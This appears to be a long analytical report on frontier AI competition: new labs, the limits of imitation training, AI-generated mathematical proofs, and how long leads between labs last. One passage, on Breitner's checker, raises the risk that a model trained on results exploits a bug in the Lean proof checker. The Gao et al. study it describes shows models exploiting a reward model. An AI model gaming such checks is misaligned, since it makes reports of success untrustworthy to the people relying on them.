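| Keen Technologies | John Carmack; Sutton since 2023 | 2022 | Agents that keep learning | $20 million |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | Sutskever, Daniel Levy | June 2024 | Better generalisation | $7 billion |
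| Ineffable Intelligence | Silver | Late 2025 | Reinforcement learning from experience | $1.1 billion |
| AMI Labs | LeCun | December 2025 | World models | $1.03 billion |

AMI raised its seed funding in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. The investors included Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

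SSI is the most secretive of the four. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 noted in *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) that it had published no research in two years. In July 2026 NVIDIA (2026) announced that it had invested after a rare look at SSI's "closely guarded research", and that SSI's compute would grow tenfold. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the investment at about $5 billion. It also reports a rumour that SSI's first model updates its parameters while it reads a document, which would be a form of continual learning. An investor expected the model within days, but SSI doesn't seem to have released it.

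SSI is also a test of how far an outsider can get with fewer chips. Sutskever told Patel that AlexNet took two graphics chips and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised by then. Sutskever answered that big labs split their compute among many products and projects, and that SSI had enough to prove an idea. But he agreed that building the very best system takes much more. By July he said that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up".

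This differs from Byrnes's scenario, in which ten chips are enough. A discoverer who needs a huge cluster has to raise money, show investors something and wait for the hardware, which gives rivals who already own clusters time to catch up.

### Would the big labs absorb the missing pieces?

Existing labs may add whatever these critics say is missing, and they have already started. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is a narrow form of learning from experience, and chatbots that write and run code use symbolic programs. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning as a likely extension of the current paradigm, and Sutton's remedy for lost plasticity is a small change to ordinary training. Meta developed V-JEPA 2 while also building language models.

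Sutton replies that researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it, and then lose to people whose methods make better use of compute. In Go, for example, AlphaGo learned first from human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing itself, soon surpassed it. However, DeepMind built both, 19 months apart, so its investment in human data did not stop it from giving that data up.

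Sutskever thinks commercial pressure makes such a change harder now. Scaling gave companies a low-risk way to spend money, so they all did the same thing, until there were "more companies than ideas". LeCun apparently had a similar concern, since he left Meta to build world models. These are good reasons to think an outsider might make the discovery, but the big labs might still copy it. Even a lab that had ignored the idea for years may put thousands of people on it within a week of seeing it work.

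Marcus sees the labs' adoption of symbolic methods as vindication. In a 2025 essay he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 owed much of their improvement to running code, which made them partly symbolic systems. His point is fair, but in making it he concedes that labs can add symbolic methods without abandoning language models.

If the labs adopt the additions, this position becomes largely the same as the view that labs sharing one recipe stay close together. It could also merge with the runaway-leader view, because the first lab to add continual learning might keep both the method and the accumulated lessons to itself. SSI's silence suggests that a determined company can keep at least the method secret for a long time.

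### When the dispute is about words

Part of this argument is only about what to call the next system. An anonymous forum post, *For the Record* (2023), offers a useful rule of thumb: a design counts as deep learning if it has millions of parameters that start at random values, sit in largely uniform layers and change by a simple procedure such as gradient descent. JEPA meets this test, and so do Sutton's networks that keep learning. LeCun and a frontier lab can therefore both be right when he calls his work a break with the industry and the lab calls it another neural network.

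The post makes two much bolder predictions. The weaker is that no deep learning design, present or future, will be enough for superintelligence, and the stronger is that the first superintelligence won't contain any deep learning at all. Among these critics, only Marcus clearly accepts something like the weaker claim, and even he wants to keep neural networks as a component. One commenter thought that any intelligent system would have to be a kind of deep learning, but this definition is so broad that no new invention could count against it.

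Other disagreements don't depend on how terms are defined. LeCun and the language-model developers make different predictions about whether a system trained mostly on text can learn to plan in the physical world. Marcus and his opponents disagree about whether reliable reasoning needs rules that engineers build in, or whether a network can learn when to call a program.

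## Can the recipe go beyond human ability?

LeCun, Sutton and Byrnes all argue that a system trained to imitate people can't become much more capable than they are. On both the convergence view and the runaway-leader view, the recipe will produce superintelligence, so both views are wrong if this limit applies to the recipe as a whole. Mathematical results from the autumn of 2026 settle part of this dispute.

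### The imitation ceiling

Let q be the probabilities with which people write each possible text and p the probabilities a model gives them. Training on human text minimises the average loss, which splits into two parts:

average loss = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

H(q) is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. KL(q‖p) measures how far the model's predictions are from the way people write, and it reaches zero only when p equals q. A perfect model by this standard would write exactly as people do, mistakes included. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the conjecture every year, and almost all of them are wrong. So until recently, the best prediction of the text under the heading "Proof of the Riemann hypothesis" was another wrong proof, and a bigger model would only have imitated the errors more closely.

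A model trained on human examples can sometimes outperform the people who produced them. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained a transformer on chess games between players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. When it always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability, it played at about 1,500. Weak players make different mistakes but often agree on the good moves. If 40 players in 100 find the best move and the other 60 are spread across ten bad ones, the average player is right 40% of the time, while a model that picks the most popular move is always right. A model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attributed to less variety in the games.

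A model trained on text from every field can also connect results from researchers who never heard of each other. Yudkowsky points out that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and write the product followed by the primes, but a model that sees the product first has to factor it to predict the primes.

So the argument is defensible if it claims only that imitation alone does not systematically push a model towards answers better than any in its training text. But imitation is only one stage of training, and developers now continue training models after it.

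### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the target. Training now tries to maximise

J(θ) = the average of r(x) over attempts x that the model itself produces

where θ is the model's parameters and r(x) is the mark for an attempt. The human probabilities q don't appear in this formula. Human text still gives the model its starting point, but a correct proof that nobody has ever written earns full marks.

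AlphaZero is the clearest historical example. Its network looks at a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate v of the final result. A search then uses the network to look ahead, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. After each game against itself, the program adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where z is the actual result and p the network's own move probabilities. (The full formula also has a small penalty on large parameters.) The network learns to reproduce what it could previously find only by searching, which makes the next search stronger. AlphaZero began with random moves and overtook Stockfish, then among the best chess programs, after four hours on thousands of specialised chips.

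DeepMind had tested the value of human examples with AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero. One network learned to predict the moves of human experts, and another learned only by playing against itself. The network trained on human games was better at predicting expert moves, but the self-play network beat it at Go within a day of training.

Board games suit this method unusually well because the rules are exact, the result is clear, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength. By contrast, a language model trained with a method like DeepSeek's learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. If each attempt succeeds with probability c, a group of n attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − c)ⁿ. With 16 attempts, about one group in seven contains a success when c is 1%, but only one in 625 does when c is 0.01%. Developers therefore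 need a supply of problems just beyond what the model can already do.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) raised a serious doubt about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. It compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with enough attempts the original models solved as many problems or more. Training seemed mostly to make the models more reliable at things they could already occasionally do. In response, *ProRL* (Nvidia, 2025) reported that much longer training on more varied tasks did produce solutions that the original model never found in any number of tries. Both papers studied models far smaller than frontier models, and the 2026 results in mathematics are better evidence of what the method can achieve.

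### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function begins as the sum ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers s. Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all its zeros, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones, have real part ½. If he was right, the number of primes up to x differs from its expected value by at most roughly √x · log x.

Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used an internal version of Claude for his proof, which he released on November 20, 2026. The proof also covers the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are distributed in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

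Alpöge chose the approach, which descends from a method Stepanov used for a related problem, counting the solutions of an equation in a finite number system. Stepanov built a polynomial that has a zero at every solution, repeated m times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats, so there can be at most D/m solutions. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a repeated zero, but Alpöge found a simplified setting in which two ideas combined to imitate one. According to Maier, Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive step, imitating many repeats with a long chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain about √X long.

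He says that Claude far outpaced him near the end and that he has yet to master large parts of the argument. The main ideas took about six weeks, from October 6 to November 16, after months of joint work on other problems. Claude had been asked to prove the hypothesis in August and failed, though Anthropic reported that the attempt produced a smaller new result about the zeta function.

The mathematician Terence Tao told Patel in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas nobody had linked, as Williams (2026) recalls in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. After a first look at the proof, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that it seems to draw on the full power of modern work in several fields. So nearly all the ingredients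 came from what people had written, but the proof combined them in a way that generations of number theorists had failed to find.

There is no readable paper. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs against fixed logical rules, containing some 819,000 theorems and lemmas. He kept back the 250,000-page written version as unreadable. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, on four grounds:

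1. The formal statement, which was already in Lean's public library, says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that library statement. Two separate tools compared them, in case the code had quietly redefined a term.
4. Lean's own checker and several independent ones accept every step.

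The proof might also have exploited a bug in Lean. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that this worried people in 2026 because AI models had become very good at finding such bugs. He had just written a checker that was itself proven never to accept a false theorem, and it accepted the proof. Breitner has not seen an AI agent cheat in this way unless someone asked it to. But the danger is inherent in learning from results, because training rewards whatever passes the check.

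### Two results that needed less guidance

A linear operator T turns one vector into another and respects addition and scaling. An invariant subspace is a set of vectors, itself closed under addition and scaling, that T never leads out of. For an operator on a finite-dimensional complex space with at least two dimensions, one always exists, because some vector is merely rescaled by T and the line through it is invariant. The invariant subspace problem asks whether this is also true of every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, where vectors have lengths and angles. (The subspace must also contain its own limits and be neither the zero vector alone nor the whole space.)

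On December 2, 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample to the invariant subspace problem. An internal Claude model found it, and the company's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. The paper is five pages long, so people can follow it, unlike the Riemann proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) rebuilt the accompanying Lean proof in isolation, and three checkers accepted it. The audit also confirmed that the statement concerns Hilbert spaces, which mattered because Per Enflo and Charles Read had found counterexamples in more general spaces decades ago. In 2023 Enflo had posted an argument that no counterexample exists in Hilbert spaces.

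The result on matrix multiplication also went against expert opinion. The standard school method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n tables of numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a large table lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Decades of further work lowered it to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2.

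In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. For two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, that means a billion operations instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors that may be very large. According to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), the company had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since re-proved it. The November paper adds that no method can do better, and Lean has checked the exponent. A model that only predicted what experts would write would have favored 2.

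### What mathematics shows about the recipe

These results and the VP ≠ VNP proofs from the same weeks show that the imitation ceiling is no longer a valid objection to the systems developers now build. They also fit the narrow reading of the recipe fairly well. Claude is a language model trained on text and then by reinforcement learning, and if Anthropic's internal models are of the same kind, the results required no new type of network.

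Marcus can fairly answer that the language model depends on Lean, which is a symbolic program. He is right that without anything to check 819,000 lemmas, the model would probably have gone wrong. But Lean's rules are general rules of logic, and nobody had to write number theory into the model by hand. The result supports his case for hybrid systems more than his case against scale.

It is less clear how much expert help the models need. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta* contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. (Williams puts that release at 706 significant results.) So how much help the models need seems to depend on the problem.

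Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Williams takes that idea seriously but also raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, in which case a model that solved the Riemann hypothesis might still be poor at planning a wedding.

### Work without an answer key

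A proof checker always gives the same result for the same proof and takes little compute to run. For most work, developers have to use a weaker check instead.

Labs can ask people which of two answers is better and train a second network, a reward model, to predict those preferences. Human judgement then becomes a limit again, and the reward model only approximates it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of this approximation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model in place of true human preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they trained a language model to score well on a small reward model, its score from that model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose for a while and then fell. The language model had found answers that the small model overrated. The decline came later when the imitating models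 were larger.

Developers can also wait for real outcomes, as Silver and Sutton recommend, which removes the human judge but may take far too long. A program can mark a million attempts at an algebra problem in a day, but nobody can found a million companies and wait five years to see which are profitable. The third option is to have a language model mark the work against written criteria. This is fast, but the model must be able to recognise good work.

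In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had an average quality score of 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 65%. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

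On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. One would expect these weaknesses if models learned persistence from tasks with a clear signal of failure. When Lean rejects a faulty proof, the model tries again, but there is no similar check for a dull report. The models also rated their own output above better human work. This weakens the case for having models grade each other in fields without an answer key, because training against such a judge would reinforce the faults it misses.

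The two leading models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks but are 17 points apart here. Benchmarks are mostly questions with checkable answers, so they may fail to measure differences that matter in ordinary work.

Epoch's staff chose the tasks, set the standard and graded the work, and other organisations might value different things. A single test also can't show whether models have reached a limit or will keep improving. Still, of the evidence from late 2026, this result is the hardest to reconcile with the narrow reading, because a superintelligence would have to far exceed the best people and these models fall short of ordinary employees at one research group. It is only weak evidence against the broad reading, because a model trained with better rewards for open-ended work would still be a large network trained by gradient descent.

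### Learning after training

A new employee who got Epoch's comments on a first report would write a better second one and still remember the lesson a year later. A language model with frozen parameters can use such comments only while they are in its input.

Part of the difficulty is how much data the models need. In the blog post *Headroom for AI development*, John Langford estimated that a child takes in roughly one word-sized piece of language per second on average. At that rate, a billion pieces would take 31 years. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 10 trillion, and Alibaba trained its 2025 model Qwen3 on about 36 trillion.

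Langford considers the usual explanations for the data gap. He estimates that the whole brain-related part of the genome holds about 2 billion bits, around a hundredth of the size of a large language model, which limits the head start evolution could have given children. Children also get data from seeing and hearing the world. If this multiplies their data by a thousand, a figure based on the saying that a picture is worth a thousand words, a gap of about ten times remains. Both estimates are very rough.

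A system that learns inefficiently can still surpass people where data are plentiful. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training, more than any person could play in hundreds of lifetimes, and became far better than any human player. Inefficient learning is a much greater handicap where examples are scarce, as with the habits of one company or the early signs of a rare disease.

Training can add new knowledge to a model's parameters, but it is hard to do this without losing old knowledge. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues taught a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then train on them. It then answered 47.0% of questions correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it studied more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. This was an early attempt with a small model.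 The results show that ordinary gradient descent can support continual learning in principle, which favours the broad reading, but that simply turning training back on is not enough.

Long projects suggest that models can get surprisingly far with little human help. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, working largely on their own for eleven days, according to Anthropic. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents stated intermediate results, checked each other's statements and wrote the proofs.

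The growing library of proved lemmas served as a shared memory. An agent with no record of earlier work could still use an earlier lemma because Lean had checked its proof. This weakens Byrnes's claim that models in a sealed box couldn't build up knowledge without changing their parameters, at least for fields where a program can certify each step. The Fermat project translated an existing human proof, so it tested endurance more than invention. The Riemann proof involved both, but Alpöge took part in the work.

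Outside mathematics, written notes are a less reliable memory. There is no sure way to check that a lesson from last month's customer meeting was correct, and a wrong note can mislead every agent that reads it. For a year-long project that relies on such lessons, there is still a strong case for changing the model's parameters.

### What researchers expected

Surveys from before these results now mainly record what experts thought. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060, so one year of progress had brought the estimate forward by 13 years.

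In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce human-level general AI. The question covered only scaling current approaches, though the result is often cited as a verdict against deep learning as a whole. Someone who expected human-level AI to come from adding continual learning to today's networks could have given the same answer as someone who rejected neural networks altogether.

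Experts underestimated AI in mathematics. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and that a panel of skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. These errors make confident claims about a ceiling on AI's abilities less credible, although experts who were wrong about mathematics may still be right about other fields.

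*Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's October release. The survey measures worries about jobs, which depend on funding as well as on what AI can do.

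### Observations that would settle it

Repeating Epoch's test on fresh tasks would help most. If the next few generations of language models outperformed Epoch's best employees, as judged by graders who didn't know which work came from a model, that would strongly support the narrow reading. The support would be even stronger if the developers had added only checkable tasks, because that would show that skill learned from proofs and programs carries over to other work. If scores on open-ended work stopped rising for several generations while results in mathematics kept coming, the sceptics would be right that the current package is specialised.

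Training a model only on old texts could test whether it can come up with new ideas outside mathematics. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested stopping the training data at 1911 and seeing whether the model arrives at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would be hard to explain as imitation, but failure would be less conclusive because there is far less text from before 1911 than modern models need.

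To test whether models need continual learning, developers could give two copies of a model the same year-long job, such as running a small company, and let only one of them update its parameters. If the copy with fixed parameters and good notes did equally well, the notes would be an adequate substitute for parameter updates. If the other copy did clearly better, that would be evidence against the narrow reading, but not against the broad reading as long as the updates were made by gradient descent.

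The broad reading is harder to refute because it allows for networks nobody has designed yet. The clearest evidence against it would be a system that learned open-ended work from about as much experience as a person gets, mainly by a method other than training a large network with gradient descent.

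## How long leads have lasted so far

If shared methods keep labs close together, a rival should match each new best model within months, but if leads compound, catching up should take longer each time. Labs have released enough models since GPT-4 in March 2023 that we can measure how long each lead lasted.

### How to measure a lag

The usual method takes the score of a follower's model on its release date and finds the first day a leading model scored at least as high. The number of days between the two dates is the lag at release.

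In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the lag of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. He used a scale that the testing company Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models over time. The Chinese company Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on September 1, so Kimi was 64 days behind.

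By December 3 it was 93 days behind, though neither model had changed. The frontier had passed 337 on September 1, and 29 more days had gone by. A follower's lag grows by one day every day until the follower releases a better model. If a lab is L days behind at each release and releases a model every T days, its average lag is L + T/2. A lab that is 64 days behind at each release and releases every 100 days is 114 days behind on average. Reports that give the lag at release make followers look closer to the frontier than reports that average the lag over every day.

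The length of a lead also depends on whether it is measured back from the follower's release or forward from the leader's. Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) when it came out on April 20, 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level 153 days before, so Moonshot was about five months behind. But K2.6 was also Moonshot's first model to beat OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out 256 days before, so GPT-5's lead over Moonshot had lasted more than eight months. The first measure shows how far behind a rival is today, while estimating how long a new lead will last requires the second.

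### Open-weight and Chinese models

Epoch AI has published several lag estimates. Most use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

| Published | Who trails whom | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open-weight models behind the best models | About 3 months | Average over the score levels both groups have reached since 2023 |
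| Around January 2026 | Chinese models behind American ones | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 | Average over every day since 2023 |
| May 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones | 4 months | Average over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026 |
| October 2026 | Open-weight models behind closed ones in cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | Look back from the score of one model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 |

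These figures do not show that the lag doubled in a year. The October 2025 estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, and Epoch AI gave it a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes the May 2026 figure. The October estimate also left out levels that open models had not yet reached, so it did not count any lead that was still running.

The first two rows differ, even though nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, partly because Meta, an American company, had the best open-weight models for much of 2023 and 2024. In the summer of 2024, Epoch rated Meta's Llama 3.1-405B on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so open models had no lag for a few weeks. Chinese models did not pass GPT-4 until May 2024, which explains the 14-month figure. The rest of the difference is probably due to method, since an average over days includes the waiting time between releases.

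The May 2026 figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the lag rose from four months to six.

Six months fits the capability gap better. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. The top score rose from 130 in June 2024 to about 159 in April 2026, or 1.3 points a month. At that rate, 8 points is about six months of progress.

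American labs have developed every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Chinese labs have never been more than 14 months behind, but the US lead over China has persisted through several generations of models, so it is durable by the definition used here. This resembles the case in the simple diffusion model where ideas spread fast enough to stop the gap from growing but not fast enough to close it.

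Lags also differ between fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier internal tests. Both ends of the newer range come from one model, GLM-5.2, which performed like a closed model from four months earlier on short, narrow tasks and like one from seven months earlier on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model in cyber ability when it came out, but still well below the best closed American models.

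Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue against using a single trend line, because benchmarks become outdated. They divide the history into eras and measure how long open models took to match the first closed model of each. In the reasoning era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, this took 8.5 months. In the era of agents, which they start with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it took 4.8 months, or 6 months if GPT-5.2 is the model to match. They conclude that catch-up time has halved with each era. On their account, a frontier lab moves ahead with a new kind of model, the others work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next such advance.

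The halving is less certain than the cycle because it rests on only three eras, and choosing GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5 is enough to weaken it. The measured gap also depends heavily on the choice of test, so two different estimates for the same companies in the reasoning era can both be right. Raschka puts DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind the first closed model to reach its score. Cloutier and colleagues say the gap took 8.5 months to close, because R1 scored 12 points below o1 on their tests and DeepSeek didn't make up the difference until its May 2025 update.

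### The frontier labs against each other

Open-weight developers mostly have fewer chips than the frontier labs, so their lag is only indirect evidence about whether one frontier lab could leave the others behind. For each model that raised the top ECI score by at least 1.5 points, the next table gives the time until another developer's model scored as high. It uses Epoch's October 2025 scores for models from 2023 and 2024 and mostly its May 2026 scores for later ones.

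| Leading model | Developer | Released | First rival to match it | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 14, 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 356 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 13, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | June 20, 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | 84 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 130 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 5, 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 110 |
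| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March 25, 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 22 |
| o3 | OpenAI | April 16, 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 84 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 7, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | November 18, 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | February 5, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 23, 2026 | No match by May 28, when Epoch's analysis ended | More than 35 |

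GPT-4 led for almost a year. None of the later leads with a known end lasted longer than 130 days, and their median is 84 days. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 became the first model to reach 323 on the scale Raschka uses, so it passed the standard version of GPT-5.5 within about seven weeks.

However, a lab can stay in front even after a rival matches one of its models. When R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025, OpenAI had already released the full o1. OpenAI led for about six months, from September 2024 until Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025. OpenAI developed eight of the eleven models in the table, and until 2026 it usually lost its lead within a few months and then regained it.

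The day counts in individual rows are approximate. Epoch re-estimates old scores as it adds tests, and the changes can be larger than the leading model's margin. In Epoch's October 2025 scores, the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro beat o3 by two points, which would end o3's lead after 50 days. In the May 2026 scores, o3 is slightly ahead of that version, so its lead lasts until Grok 4. Some models also have no score. These problems could move the end of a lead by weeks, but they could hardly hide a lead of a year.

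Meta's record is more erratic. Its Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, scored about 133, a level OpenAI had passed in September 2024. Meta then released nothing better on this scale for a year, so by early April 2026 it was almost 19 months behind. On April 8 it cut that lag to two months by releasing Muse Spark, which scored 155, a level Anthropic and OpenAI had first reached 62 days earlier. So a long lag is a poor guide to whether a rich company can return to the frontier.

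Meta has since fallen back, at least judging by the models that outsiders have tested. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Meta's Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calls the frontier "a two-horse race" and reports that the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI were tied at about 174 on Epoch's index in late November.

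### Why the true lags may be longer

Most of these scores come from public benchmarks, and developers can train on tasks that closely resemble the questions. Private benchmarks are harder to prepare for because their questions are secret. In mid-2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Both lags had grown since early 2025, when R1 came out.

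The figure from private tests may be somewhat too high. People who run private tests on Chinese models often use outside hosting companies to keep the questions from the developer, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI has also had access to some of the questions in one private mathematics test. But Epoch AI also cites weaker results on private tests as a reason its own estimate may be too low.

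Benchmarks also favour coding and other work that a program can mark. Two of the four tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose for the era of agents are about software. Followers can practise on such tasks relatively easily, as Lambert's account of training environments would suggest, so the lag is probably longer in fields where a program can't mark the work. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they still prefer Fable for daily work, which they attribute partly to Anthropic's better software around the model. The tie between Anthropic and OpenAI may also hide a difference, since their models were 17 points apart when Epoch graded real research tasks by hand.

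Release dates can also mislead. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate the delay for Claude Fable 5 at about 114 days. What matters is the difference between the two labs' delays:

lag in ability = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader holds its model for 114 days before release, and the follower holds its own for 30 days and releases it 64 days after the leader, the follower's lag in ability is 64 + 114 − 30 = 148 days. If both hold their models for equally long, the lag equals the gap between the release dates.

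Every public comparison also leaves out unreleased models. In November 2026 OpenAI published a chart of its models' loss, which measures how well they predict text (lower is better). Parekh reads the losses as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, and 0.73 for an unreleased model. By this measure, the gap between the unreleased model and GPT-6.2 Astra is larger than the gap between the two public models. Labs measure this loss on their own data, so the numbers can't show whether OpenAI's unreleased model is better than Anthropic's. Unreleased models matter for leads mainly because labs can use them in their own research.

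### Two proofs of VP ≠ VNP

Mathematical results are one of the few ways to see how the labs' unreleased models compare. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979.

Valiant's conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the two formulas still differ only in their signs, and the permanent uses only plus signs. Yet the permanent is far harder to calculate. For a table with n rows, known methods need roughly n³ steps for the determinant and about 2ⁿ for the permanent. With 50 rows, that is 125,000 steps against about a million billion. Valiant conjectured that no method using additions and multiplications could calculate the permanent in a polynomial number of steps,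 such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰.

Anthropic's paper appeared first, and OpenAI's followed 3 hours and 47 minutes later, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). If OpenAI had only begun after reading Anthropic's paper, this would be a lead of four hours. The differences between the proofs make that very unlikely. As Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains, they give different minimum numbers of steps:

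Anthropic: exp(c · (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: exp(c · (log n)^(5/4))

Here c is a positive constant that may differ between the two bounds. A polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k · log n), so a bound with a power of log n above 1 in the exponent eventually outgrows every polynomial. Both bounds therefore prove the conjecture, but Anthropic's is stronger. A lab that had copied the first paper would have had little reason to publish a weaker bound. OpenAI also published about 440,000 lines of Lean code, six times as many as Anthropic. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

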